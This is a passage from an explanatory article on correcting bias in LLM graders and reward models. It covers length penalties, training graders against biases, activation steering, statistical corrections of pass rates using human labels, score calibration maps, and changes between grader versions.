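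The study's main result is an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench from combining the fixed penalty with local regression. But this combination did much worse than local regression alone when models received length instructions. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer on RewardBench is usually the right one, which makes the benchmark an easy test for any correction that favours shorter answers. The gain may therefore be smaller on other data.

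The rankings provide better evidence because Chatbot Arena bases its results on people's votes. After correction, the best reward model's ranking correlated at 0.975 with Chatbot Arena's ranking from February 2024. Overall, local regression brought the reward models' rankings closer to human preferences, about as well as the length-controlled regression did.

### Does removing length remove quality?

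The main objection to these corrections is that longer answers may be better because they say more. Huang and colleagues' method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If that is false, the typical reward for long answers partly reflects their quality, and subtracting it penalises them unfairly.

In the earlier router example, the grader picks the longer answer in 75 of 100 pairs, while people rightly prefer it in 60. Removing the entire length effect would lower the 75 to about 50. The grader would then pick the longer answer about 10 times too rarely instead of 15 times too often.

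Defenders of the correction can point out that it still lets a long answer win if it is better than other answers of its length. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human preferences makes models write much longer answers without improving the content. In another study they cite, a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary reward models. If models have learned to add words because graders reward length, much of the extra length is probably padding.

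The team's training experiment supports this reply to some extent. They trained two language models on the original rewards and on the corrected ones. The corrected rewards raised the length-controlled win rate by a further 7 to 9.5 points, though this result is partly circular because the test also corrects for length. On eight other benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths and general knowledge, training on the original rewards lowered the models' average results, and correcting the rewards made this loss smaller. If the correction had mainly removed useful content, the loss should have grown.

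The corrected rankings usually agreed better with a length-adjusted version of Chatbot Arena's human rankings than with the ordinary version. This could mean that the correction removed a bias that people share with LLM graders, or that both adjustments removed something people rightly valued.

Huang and colleagues' method lets developers remove just part of the length effect by multiplying the correction by a constant. In the router example, the grader's 75% corresponds to log-odds of 1.10 and people's 60% to 0.41. Removing 63% of the effect would lower the grader's figure to match people's, if the length gap is similar in every pair. The developer would need human labels to work out how much to remove, and the result would still include any length bias in those labels.

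### Training graders against twelve biases

Developers who can retrain a grader may try to remove the bias from the model itself. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* groups twelve biases into four categories:

- Surface features of an answer: length, citations, attractive formatting, confidence, flattery, emotional tone and specific-sounding detail.
- Context: a claimed majority opinion, or a phrase such as "let me think about it" that makes the second answer look like a correction of the first.
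- Presentation: the order of the answers.
- Identity: statements of the author's gender or race.

The training data began with prompts that each had a better and a worse answer. For biases in the answer itself, GPT-4o wrote additional wrong answers that prominently showed the suspect feature. It then checked whether the original good answer was still better, and the team discarded the 11.9% of new examples that failed this check. For context and presentation biases, the team changed the surrounding text or the order.

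Graders that write out their verdicts began by imitating examples of GPT-4o's reasoning. They then practised on the new pairs and received a reward for each correct verdict. Reward models learned to score the good answer above both the original bad answer and the misleading ones at the same time.

The table compares training with and without the biased examples. Bias sensitivity is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the misleading feature is added. The other figures are the percentage of verdicts that are correct.

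| Grader | Biased examples in training | Original pairs | Biased pairs | Bias sensitivity | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | No | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 |
| | Yes | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | No | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 60.9 |
| | Yes | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | No | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 89.4 | 60.6 |
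| | Yes | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 89.9 | 56.6 |

Bias sensitivity fell by about half for the grader that writes its verdicts and by about two thirds for the two reward models. All three became slightly less accurate on the original pairs and lost 2.6 to 4 points on JudgeBench.

Adding more biased examples gave little further benefit. For the grader with written verdicts, one biased pair for every four ordinary ones reduced sensitivity to 10.8%. With equal numbers of each, sensitivity was 11.9%, while accuracy on another general benchmark, RMB, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%. The paper suggests that too many biased examples weaken the signal about quality and lead the grader to focus on the biased features.

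### Reward models that overcorrect

The clearest evidence of overcorrection comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that a fixed length penalty tended to make reward models prefer shorter answers. Some of the 33 models already preferred shorter answers before any correction, and a length penalty makes that bias worse.

The training results suggest a similar problem. A grader that ignored the misleading features should be about equally accurate with and without them, but after training, all three graders were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the biased pairs than on the original ones. In most of the tests, the worse answer has the suspect feature, so a grader can gain accuracy by penalising that feature.

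Part of this gain may come from how the team built the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked many of the rewritten pairs, and the team kept only those where it still preferred the right answer, which may have favoured pairs whose right answer was easier to recognise. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model without the special training, also corrected 243 of its 510 original errors on the biased pairs. But it misjudged 288 pairs that it had previously judged correctly, so its overall accuracy fell. All 18 existing graders in the study lost accuracy on the biased pairs, while the three specially trained ones gained.

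Overcorrection is therefore a plausible explanation, but only a balanced test, in which the better answer sometimes has the suspect feature, could confirm it. The gender and race tests attach the identity statement to the better answer, but the published post-training results combine all twelve biases.

### Changing a grader's activations

A more experimental approach changes the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing a prompt. Xu and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to each bias. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, which scored answers from 1 to 10.

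The team ran each answer through the grader with and without a cue, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. They kept the pairs in which the cue changed the score by at least 2 points and calculated the difference in the grader's activations for each pair. They estimated the bias direction, *v*, by taking a typical value of these differences. They also used methods that find the boundary between biased and unbiased activations, which gave partly similar directions.

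The team then changed the activations *h* at one layer of the model while it was grading:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*.

With a positive α, the grader scored ordinary answers as if they carried the cue. With a negative α, its scores for answers that carried the cue were close to their original scores. At least 93% of its outputs remained valid. Moving the activations equally far in a random direction had less than a tenth of the effect, so disturbing the model doesn't alone explain the change.

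The direction might still represent low scores in general instead of a particular bias. To check this, the team applied the direction for one bias to answers affected by another. The effect was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than with the matching direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than with a random one. The directions for different biases therefore seem to partly overlap, and a developer would need a separate direction for each bias.

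Xu and colleagues present subtracting the direction as a test of what causes the bias, not as a repair. To use it as a repair, a developer would first have to know which answers the cue had affected, because subtracting the direction from every answer could raise the scores of answers that had no cue. The steering tests also covered only three cues, all of which lower scores, so they don't show whether the method would remove a preference for long answers.

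The activations could help identify the affected answers. A simple predictor based on them estimated whether a cue would lower the grader's score by at least 1 point. On three benchmarks not used to train it, the predictor ranked a randomly chosen affected answer above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text. A developer could use such a predictor to decide which scores a person should check.

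### What each repair requires

| Repair | Extra model calls | Labels | Access to the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade in both orders | Twice as many grading calls | None | No |
| Delete the author label | None | None | No |
| Rewrite in a common style | One per answer | None | No |
| Compare on five dimensions | Two longer calls per pair | None | No |
| DIAL | None if the existing verdicts mix the orders suitably | Some human comparisons | No |
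| Length-controlled win rate | None | None | No |
| Local regression | None | None | No |
| Training against biases | None when grading | Pairs with a known better answer | Yes |
| Changing activations | About 100 test runs to set the strength for each bias | None, but matched answers with and without the cue | Yes |

Most developers who use a closed model can't use the last two options. Deleting a label adds almost no cost, while grading in both orders doubles the cost of grading. The length corrections take little compute. Huang and colleagues corrected 300,000 rewards in 30 seconds on one ordinary processor, and a few hundred scored answers were enough to estimate the length effect. Both length corrections work without human labels, but a developer needs such labels to tell how much of the length effect is bias and how much reflects better answers.

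## How can a small set of human labels correct automated scores?

Human labels can also correct a system's average score directly, even if the developer doesn't know which feature misled the grader. If people and the grader both score a calibration set, the developer can use those scores to correct the average for thousands of answers that only the grader has scored.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a grader passes or fails each answer, and a developer wants to know what share of a system's answers people would pass. The calibration set provides two rates. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good answers that the grader passes. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the grader passes a share *q*₁ of the good answers and wrongly passes a share 1 − *q*₀ of the bad ones, so the raw pass rate is

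*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM graders.

Take a grader with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7. If half of a system's answers are good, the grader passes 45 good answers and 15 bad ones in every 100, a raw rate of 60%. If 60% of another system's answers are good, it passes 54 good and 12 bad, or 66%. The raw scores flatter both systems and shrink the gap between them from 10 points to 6. The formula restores both true rates:

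(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50 and (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.60.

Raw rates can also be too low. With the same grader, a true rate of 90% appears as 84%. This happens only when the true rate is above 75%, the point at which the grader fails as many good answers as it passes bad ones. Gaps between systems always shrink, because the raw gap is the true gap multiplied by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1. If that factor is zero, the grader passes good and bad answers equally often, and no correction can recover the true rate.

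The same idea works for scales with more than two grades. The developer replaces the two rates with a table showing how often answers of each true grade receive each possible grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers scored on a six-point reviewing scale by a grader that avoided the extremes. The grader gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction lowered the estimate to 265. But a six-grade table has 36 entries, so this correction takes many more labels than correcting a pass rate, especially for rare grades.

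### The cost in precision

The developer has to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ from a limited number of labels, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. If the grader scores *n* answers and the calibration set has *m*₁ good answers and *m*₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

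The first term shrinks as the grader scores more answers, which is inexpensive. The other two terms shrink only with more human labels. The denominator magnifies all three terms when the grader is weak.

In this example, the correction removes the bias but leaves a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points, given 1,000 graded answers, 100 good and 100 bad calibration answers, and a true rate of 50%. The developer would get a smaller margin, about ±7 points, by ignoring the grader and having people label 200 randomly chosen answers instead.

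Lee and colleagues worked out when using the grader with this formula gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the grader can score unlimited answers, both must exceed about 85%, even at a true rate of 50%, the most favourable case. Under the same assumptions, if both are 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

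The correction reduced bias on real votes. In the main Chatbot Arena test, GPT-4.1-mini judged answers from six chatbots, most of them from 2023, and 10% of the votes served as the calibration set. Across 100 random splits, correction brought the average error in every model's win rate closer to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

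A better mix of good and bad answers in the labelled set can narrow the intervals. For an accurate grader, Lee and colleagues recommend about (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)] bad answers for every good one. With the example grader and a raw rate of 84%, the ratio is 0.33, so a set of 200 should have about 150 good answers and 50 bad ones. The set needs more good answers because most of the system's answers are good, so an error in the estimated sensitivity affects more of them. A developer can plan this mix only by choosing from answers that people have already labelled, because nobody knows beforehand which new answers are good.

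### How length bias breaks the correction

The formula assumes that the grader makes the same errors on the new answers as on the calibration set. This assumption can fail if the grader has a length bias. Suppose the example grader passes 50% of bad long answers and 10% of bad short ones, and still passes 90% of good answers of either length. If half of the bad answers in the calibration set are long, the grader passes 30% of them overall, which gives the specificity of 0.7 used above.

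Suppose one system writes only long answers and half of them are good. The grader passes 45 good answers and 25 bad ones in every 100, so the raw rate is 70%. The formula corrects this to (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 67%, although the true rate is 50%. A system that writes only short answers, half of them good, gets a raw rate of 50% and a corrected rate of 33%. The two systems are equally good, but the raw scores put them 20 points apart and the correction widens the gap to 33. Dividing by 0.6 is supposed to restore a real difference that the grader's errors had shrunk, but here it enlarges a false difference.

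Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as long and short answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. For the long answers, specificity is 0.5 and the corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 50%. For the short answers, specificity is 0.9 and the corrected rate is (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 50%. Unlike regression on length, this method doesn't count the value of useful extra content as bias, because people have judged which long answers are good.

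Each group needs enough labels of its own, and the group with the strongest bias needs the most. With 50 good and 50 bad long answers in the calibration set, the 95% margin of error for the long-answer system would be about ±20 points, no matter how many answers the grader scored. Grouping also corrects only for biases tied to features the developer has thought of. Drawing the calibration set from the answers of the system under test avoids this problem, since the set should contain the same mix of lengths, styles and topics. But a leaderboard would then need new labels for every system.

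### Prediction-powered inference

A method from 2023 called prediction-powered inference corrects an average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It takes the grader's average on the unlabelled answers and adds the average gap between human and grader on the labelled ones:

estimate = average grader score (unlabelled) + average of (human score − grader score) (labelled).

Suppose a grader passes 600 of 1,000 answers from one system. People label another 100 answers from the same system and pass 52 of them, while the grader passes 61, because it wrongly fails 5 good answers and wrongly passes 14 bad ones. The human pass rate is 9 points lower than the grader's, so the corrected estimate of the system's pass rate is 60% − 9% = 51%. The method works the same way for scores from 1 to 10, or any other number that can be averaged.

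Another way to write this estimate is to start from the human labels, which gave 52%, and add the difference between the grader's two averages, 60% − 61%. A tuned version multiplies that difference by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (grader's unlabelled average − grader's labelled average).

Setting λ to 1 gives the standard method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The software chooses the value that should give the smallest variance. In the example, λ is about 0.58 and the estimate is 51.4%. The table compares the results, with approximate 95% margins.

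| Method | Estimated pass rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 60% | ±3 points |
| 100 human labels alone | 52% | ±10 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 50% | ±13 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 51% | ±9 points |
| Tuned version | 51% | ±8 points |

The grader's own figure has the smallest margin of error because that margin accounts only for the random selection of answers it scored. With 10,000 answers, the margin would be ±1 point, but the figure would be just as biased.

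*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied the tuned version to product search, to estimate what share of the top four results were relevant. Human labels for 30 queries gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding verdicts on 60,000 more queries from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, reduced the standard error to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would have given. Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86 at a twelfth of the cost. Grading 3,000 queries gave almost the same precision as grading 60,000, because beyond 3,000 nearly all of the remaining uncertainty came from the 30 labelled queries.

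Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 graded queries to rank three versions of a live search system, and an experiment on real customers confirmed the order. The winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. The grader alone could not distinguish the versions because it inflated all their scores by similar amounts.

### When each method is valid

Prediction-powered inference is valid whatever causes the grader's errors, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation. The average gap between human and automated scores then includes the effects of length, position and anything else that distorts the grader's scores. A developer who labels only difficult answers, or only those on which two graders disagree, breaks this condition unless the calculation weights the labelled answers to compensate.

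Calibration sets are expensive, so developers often want to reuse an old one, but this affects the two methods differently. Suppose that 70% of the answers in the old set are good and that the grader has the error rates from the earlier example. It passes 72% of the set, so the average gap is only −2 points. If a new system has a true rate of 50% and a raw rate of 60%, prediction-powered inference subtracts those 2 points and gives 58%. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity gives the correct 50%, because it takes only the error rates from the old set, and these haven't changed. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, this formula was the only one of five estimates that remained unbiased when the calibration and test sets had different true rates.

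The table adds the two systems from the length example. In every row the system's true pass rate is 50%.

| Calibration set and new system | Raw rate | Sensitivity and specificity | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the set is good; same error rates on the new system | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| Half the set is long; new system writes only long answers | 70% | 67% | 60% |
| Half the set is long; new system writes only short answers | 50% | 33% | 40% |
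| Random sample of the long-answer system's own output | 70% | 50% | 50% |

(In the middle two rows, half of the answers in the set are good, whatever their length.)

When the old set has a different mix of lengths, neither method gives the right answer. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the same 10 points from both systems' scores, leaving the false gap at 20 points, while the other formula widens it. With a fresh random sample from the system under test, both methods are right on average, so the choice between them depends mainly on precision.

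In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity formula when the calibration sample is random, the grader is imperfect and the samples are large. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference does as well as any standard estimator can. In simulations where the grader was right 60% of the time on both good and bad answers, the formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned version's.

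The team then tested the methods on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, about 400 to 500 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the graders. In each of 1,000 random splits, the team used 10% of the votes as human labels and calculated 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate. If a method is valid, its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true win rate, should be about 90%.

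| Method | Coverage | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | From 0% to nearly 100% | not listed |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| Tuned version | Close to 90% | 27 to 30 points |

The grader's own intervals never contained the true rate in three of the six combinations of grader and model pair: GPT-4o-mini on Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both graders on Claude against Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2's intervals almost always contained the true rate on Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro, where its errors in the two directions happened to cancel out. A developer without human labels could not have known which case applied.

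The sensitivity and specificity formula gave almost useless intervals because the graders were so weak. On the Qwen3 pair, *q*₀ + *q*₁ was about 1.14 for both graders, and random guessing would give 1. The formula divides by this sum minus 1, or about 0.14, which multiplies any sampling error by about seven.

Even the tuned version probably gained little from the graders. Each split had only 41 to 49 human labels, and with that many labels the usual formula gives a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide. The comparison shows that corrected intervals contain the true value as often as they should, but not that they were narrower than intervals from the labels alone.

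### Mapping individual scores

A developer may want to correct every score, for instance to set a threshold for releasing single answers. The calibration set can be used to fit a map that turns each grader score into an estimate of the score a person would give. The maps differ mainly in how flexible they are:

- A linear map has the form *a* + *b* × score. It can fix a grader that is too strict, or one that uses too little of the scale.
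- A quantile map matches ranks. If the grader gives 3 or less to 40% of the answers and people give 4 or less to 40%, a 3 becomes a 4.
- Isotonic regression finds the rising step function that comes closest to the human scores.
- A flow-based map uses a small neural network to move each score gradually to its new value, so it can follow almost any smooth curve.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a linear map with a flow-based one using 100 and 1,500 labelled items. GPT-4 scores from 1 to 5 stood in for human ratings. The simulated grader scored answers about 0.7 points too low on average, sometimes gave extra credit for wordiness, and followed a curve that no straight line can reproduce. With 100 labels, the linear map was 1.10 + 0.86 × score, which turns a 3 into 3.68.

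The table gives the results on 200 other items. Typical error is the average distance from the reference score. Shape mismatch compares the whole distribution of scores with the reference distribution and is 0 when the two are identical.

| Map | Labelled items | Error in the average | Typical error | Shape mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
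| Linear | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Flow-based | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Flow-based | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

Either map nearly corrects the average score with 100 human labels. The linear map stops improving there because it can only fit a straight line, while the flow-based map keeps improving with more labels. Morandi therefore recommends the linear map for about 100 labelled items and the flow-based map for 1,000 or more.

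The evidence for that rule is weak. With 100 labels, the flow already had the lower typical error, and the linear map was better only on shape. The flow results come from a single run, while the linear map's typical error varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs. The simulation also included a curve chosen so that a linear map would fit it poorly, which left room for the flow to improve with extra labels.

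A test on real graders found much less difference between the maps. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) fitted 17 methods to the scores of four graders, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, on five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. Quantile matching ranked first overall. It reduced the typical error from about 0.77 points to 0.53, compared with 0.55 for both the linear and the flow-based map and 0.57 for isotonic regression. Its advantage was clearer in reproducing the spread of human scores, as might be expected of a method that matches distributions.

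More labels also helped less than in the simulation. For methods fitted to all the available labels at once, ten times as many labels reduced the typical error by 4.3%. For methods that learn from one label or one batch at a time, stopping after 200 labels gave about the same error as using them all, and stopping after 100 was about 2% worse. A few hundred labels and a simple map therefore seem a reasonable default for one task with a fixed rubric. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric, probably because the same grader score means different things on different items.

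Calibration also made some cheap graders nearly as accurate as expensive ones. GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model, had a larger typical error than GPT-5 before calibration, which closed 84% of the gap on average across all the methods. But the gap between GPT-5 and the even smaller Qwen3.5-2B widened, possibly because the software often failed to read Qwen3.5-2B's output.

Combining several graders requires more labels. Seven graders that each pass or fail an answer can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, and a table that assigns an estimate to each pattern needs labelled examples of all of them. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared such tables with simpler ways of combining the scores, such as weighted sums. The simpler methods had a lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, and the difference was statistically clear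 in 11. Tables did better in a simulation where the correct answer depended on the exact combination of six verdicts, once there were enough labels to cover the patterns.

### What a score map can't repair

All four maps take only the grader's score as input, so they can't correct a bias that affects some answers more than others. Suppose a long answer and a short one both get a 4, but people would give the long one 3.5 and the short one 4.5. Each map would give both answers the same corrected score. A map would need length as a second input to treat them differently.

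The maps change the scale of the scores but keep the answers in the same order, apart from ties. If a grader ranks a padded answer above a better one, calibration can't put the better one ahead. In the test by Subasic and colleagues, the median rank correlation between graders and people was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

### How much information a grader adds

How much a grader can improve an estimate depends on *R*², the share of the variation in human scores that its scores explain. With a random calibration sample and unlimited graded answers, a tuned linear correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *R*²). The table shows the effect for a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels.

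| *R*² | Reduction in standard error | Human labels needed with the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.085 | 4.3% | 915 |
| 0.25 | 13% | 750 |
| 0.50 | 29% | 500 |
| 0.80 | 55% | 200 |

Divekar's result, a 21% reduction, corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.38. The first row comes from *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), an audit of graders on workplace tasks. It compared 33 grader configurations, built from models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini, with 4,501 ratings from US workers. The workers scored AI-written responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in, using a nine-point scale on which a 7 means that a response is just good enough to use without edits.

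The graders could partly predict which of two responses a worker preferred. The best grader agreed with the workers' order on 65.8% of pairs, counting ties as half. A simple statistical model that used only the words in the response, trained on 36,649 other ratings, reached 64.3%.

However, their scores were on very different scales. Workers gave 61.1% of the responses a 7 or higher, compared with 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave almost every response a similar score. On average, Opus scored responses 3.23 points lower than the workers did. Good ordering didn't prevent such errors, because subtracting three points from every score doesn't change the order.

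Lyu and Thompson then calibrated the scores with isotonic regression. For the 32 configurations with nearly complete results, this reduced the error in the average to at most 0.003 points. But the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. The standard deviation of those ratings was 1.94 points, and it fell only to 1.85 after accounting for the best grader's predictions.

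At that level, grader scores can reduce the standard error of an estimate by at most about 4.3%, the equivalent of adding 9 labels to every 100. In the audit, the variation in the tuned method's estimates ranged from 4% lower to 2% higher than with human labels alone. The main version of prediction-powered inference gave wider intervals than human labels alone at every label budget. Lyu and Thompson also cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a grader no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

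Part of the 91.5% that the graders' scores left unexplained may be disagreement between workers. Each response had only one rating, so the audit can't separate a grader's mistake from one worker's unusual opinion. The graders may therefore be better at judging quality than the 8.5% suggests. Whatever its source, the noise still limits the gain in precision for a developer who has to estimate an average from such ratings.

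Calibration also has to target the figure that the developer plans to report. When the scores were calibrated to predict workers' average rating, counting those of 7 or more still gave acceptance rates that were typically off by 10.7 points, because calibrated scores cluster around the average and too few reach the threshold. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error in the overall rate to 0.1 points or less. A constant estimated from the human labels, without the grader, did about as well. It gave every response the same probability of being acceptable, about 61%, so it contained no information about which responses were good.

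## Does a correction still hold when the grading model is replaced?

A correction for bias fits one model with one prompt on one kind of task. If the model changes, the old correction can make the results worse, even when the new model is a better grader. The example grader from the discussion of pass rates passed 90% of good answers and failed 70% of bad ones. Suppose its replacement still passes 90% of good answers but fails 90% of bad ones. For a system whose answers are half good, the replacement's raw pass rate is 50%, which is correct. The old correction would lower it to (0.50 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 33%.

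Developers can't always avoid replacing a grading model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) describes losing access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through a study of essay grading, when the provider restricted it as a legacy model.

### Three version changes on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. They compared Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2. All six are open models, so the team could fix the exact weights and rule out unannounced changes by a provider.

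The graders scored research proposals from a set of 348 taken from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals' soundness and identified their flaws. The team used 48 of the proposals as fixed reference items, including 12 sound ones and 12 flawed ones. It preregistered its main tests before collecting the scores for each stage. The 14,882 model calls include later tests on closed models and on code review.

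The paper distinguishes three kinds of failure. In this invented example, the average rises from 6 to 7 in all three, so readers can't tell them apart by the average alone.

| Proposal | Old grader | Scores shift | Order changes | Scores bunch together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

- If all scores shift, the developer can recalibrate. Subtracting one point restores the old scores.
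- If the order changes, the developer has to grade the old items again or keep the old grader. Subtracting a point would fix the average but leave A, previously the worst proposal, in second place.
- If scores bunch together, the developer should withhold the new grader, because its scores no longer distinguish the proposals.

Zhang and Yang represent a score as *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*), where *z* contains the grader's assessments on criteria such as soundness and novelty, *w* contains their weights, *b* is an offset, and *g* is an increasing function that converts the total into a score. Changing *b* shifts the scores, changing *w* can reorder them, and a flatter *g* brings them closer together.

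Suppose one proposal gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while another gets 4 and 8. With equal weights, both score 6. If the new version of the grading model gives soundness three quarters of the weight, they score 7 and 5. A map from old overall scores to new ones can't reproduce this difference, because it would give both proposals the same new score.

The table gives the results for the real graders. The first three columns of figures are in standard deviations, and a positive shift means the new version is more lenient.

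| Version change | Shift on reference items | Shift on other proposals | Gap between sound and flawed items | Top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | +0.31 | +0.33 | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | −0.30 | −0.11 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | +0.65 | +0.45 | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% | 86% |

Newer graders were not consistently stricter. Qwen and Mistral became more lenient, and Gemma's small shift on the other proposals could be due to chance. Zhang and Yang classify Qwen's change mainly as a shift, Gemma's as a change of order, and Mistral's as bunching.

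Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so a developer who read the justifications could have missed the problem. When the team asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed reference items than in the sound ones. Changing the randomness setting didn't help, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reduced the share of reference items with the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%.

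The version change caused only part of the 59% turnover in the top 30%. Mistral 3.1 replaced 38% of its selection when it scored the same proposals twice. After allowing for such random changes, the study attributes 12 percentage points of turnover to the new version for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These figures imply total turnover of about 38%, 52% and 34%, which matches the table only for Qwen. Different handling of ties may explain the discrepancy, because when 93% of proposals have the same score, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides most of the top 30%.

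### Shared facts and recalibration

Two versions of a model might score a proposal differently because one has more information about its subject. To test this, the team gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts from each proposal. If that difference had caused the gap between their scores, the list should have closed it.

Any added text might change the scores, though, so the team also tried placebo lists. These looked similar but contained general statements, such as a definition of reinforcement learning, that gave no information about the proposal's quality. The table shows the gap between versions in standard deviations.

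| Added text | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Real facts | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Placebo | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The placebo narrowed the gap at least as much as the real facts. Without the placebo, the team might have credited the facts with an improvement that came from the prompt's format. But the lists covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found, so information written by experts might work better. Short descriptions of the flaws narrowed the gap for Qwen but not in a preregistered repeat on Mistral.

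A new version of a model can differ from the old one in how susceptible it is to misleading text. In another placebo test, the team attached descriptions of a different proposal's flaws to sound proposals. Qwen 3.5 lowered its scores by 0.95 points, and Qwen 3.6 by only 0.30. A correction based on the old version's reaction would have been about three times as large as the new version needed.

Recalibration corrected the average better than the individual scores. The team fitted a straight line to predict each new score from the old one. For Qwen, a line fitted to 40 or more proposals usually removed most of the average shift. But even a line fitted to all 220 proposals in the main pool reduced the standard deviation of the differences for individual proposals by less than 8%, from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

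Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Gemma 3 had separated sound and flawed proposals poorly, so its scores were a poor guide to which ones to lower.

Some of the remaining differences were random, so no map could have removed them. When items were scored repeatedly, the item-level differences had a reliability of 0.81 out of 1 for Gemma, but only 0.25 for Qwen. Not all the changes were harmful. Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five graders. A developer who kept Gemma 3 to preserve the old order would miss this improvement.

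### Re-auditing with fixed reference items

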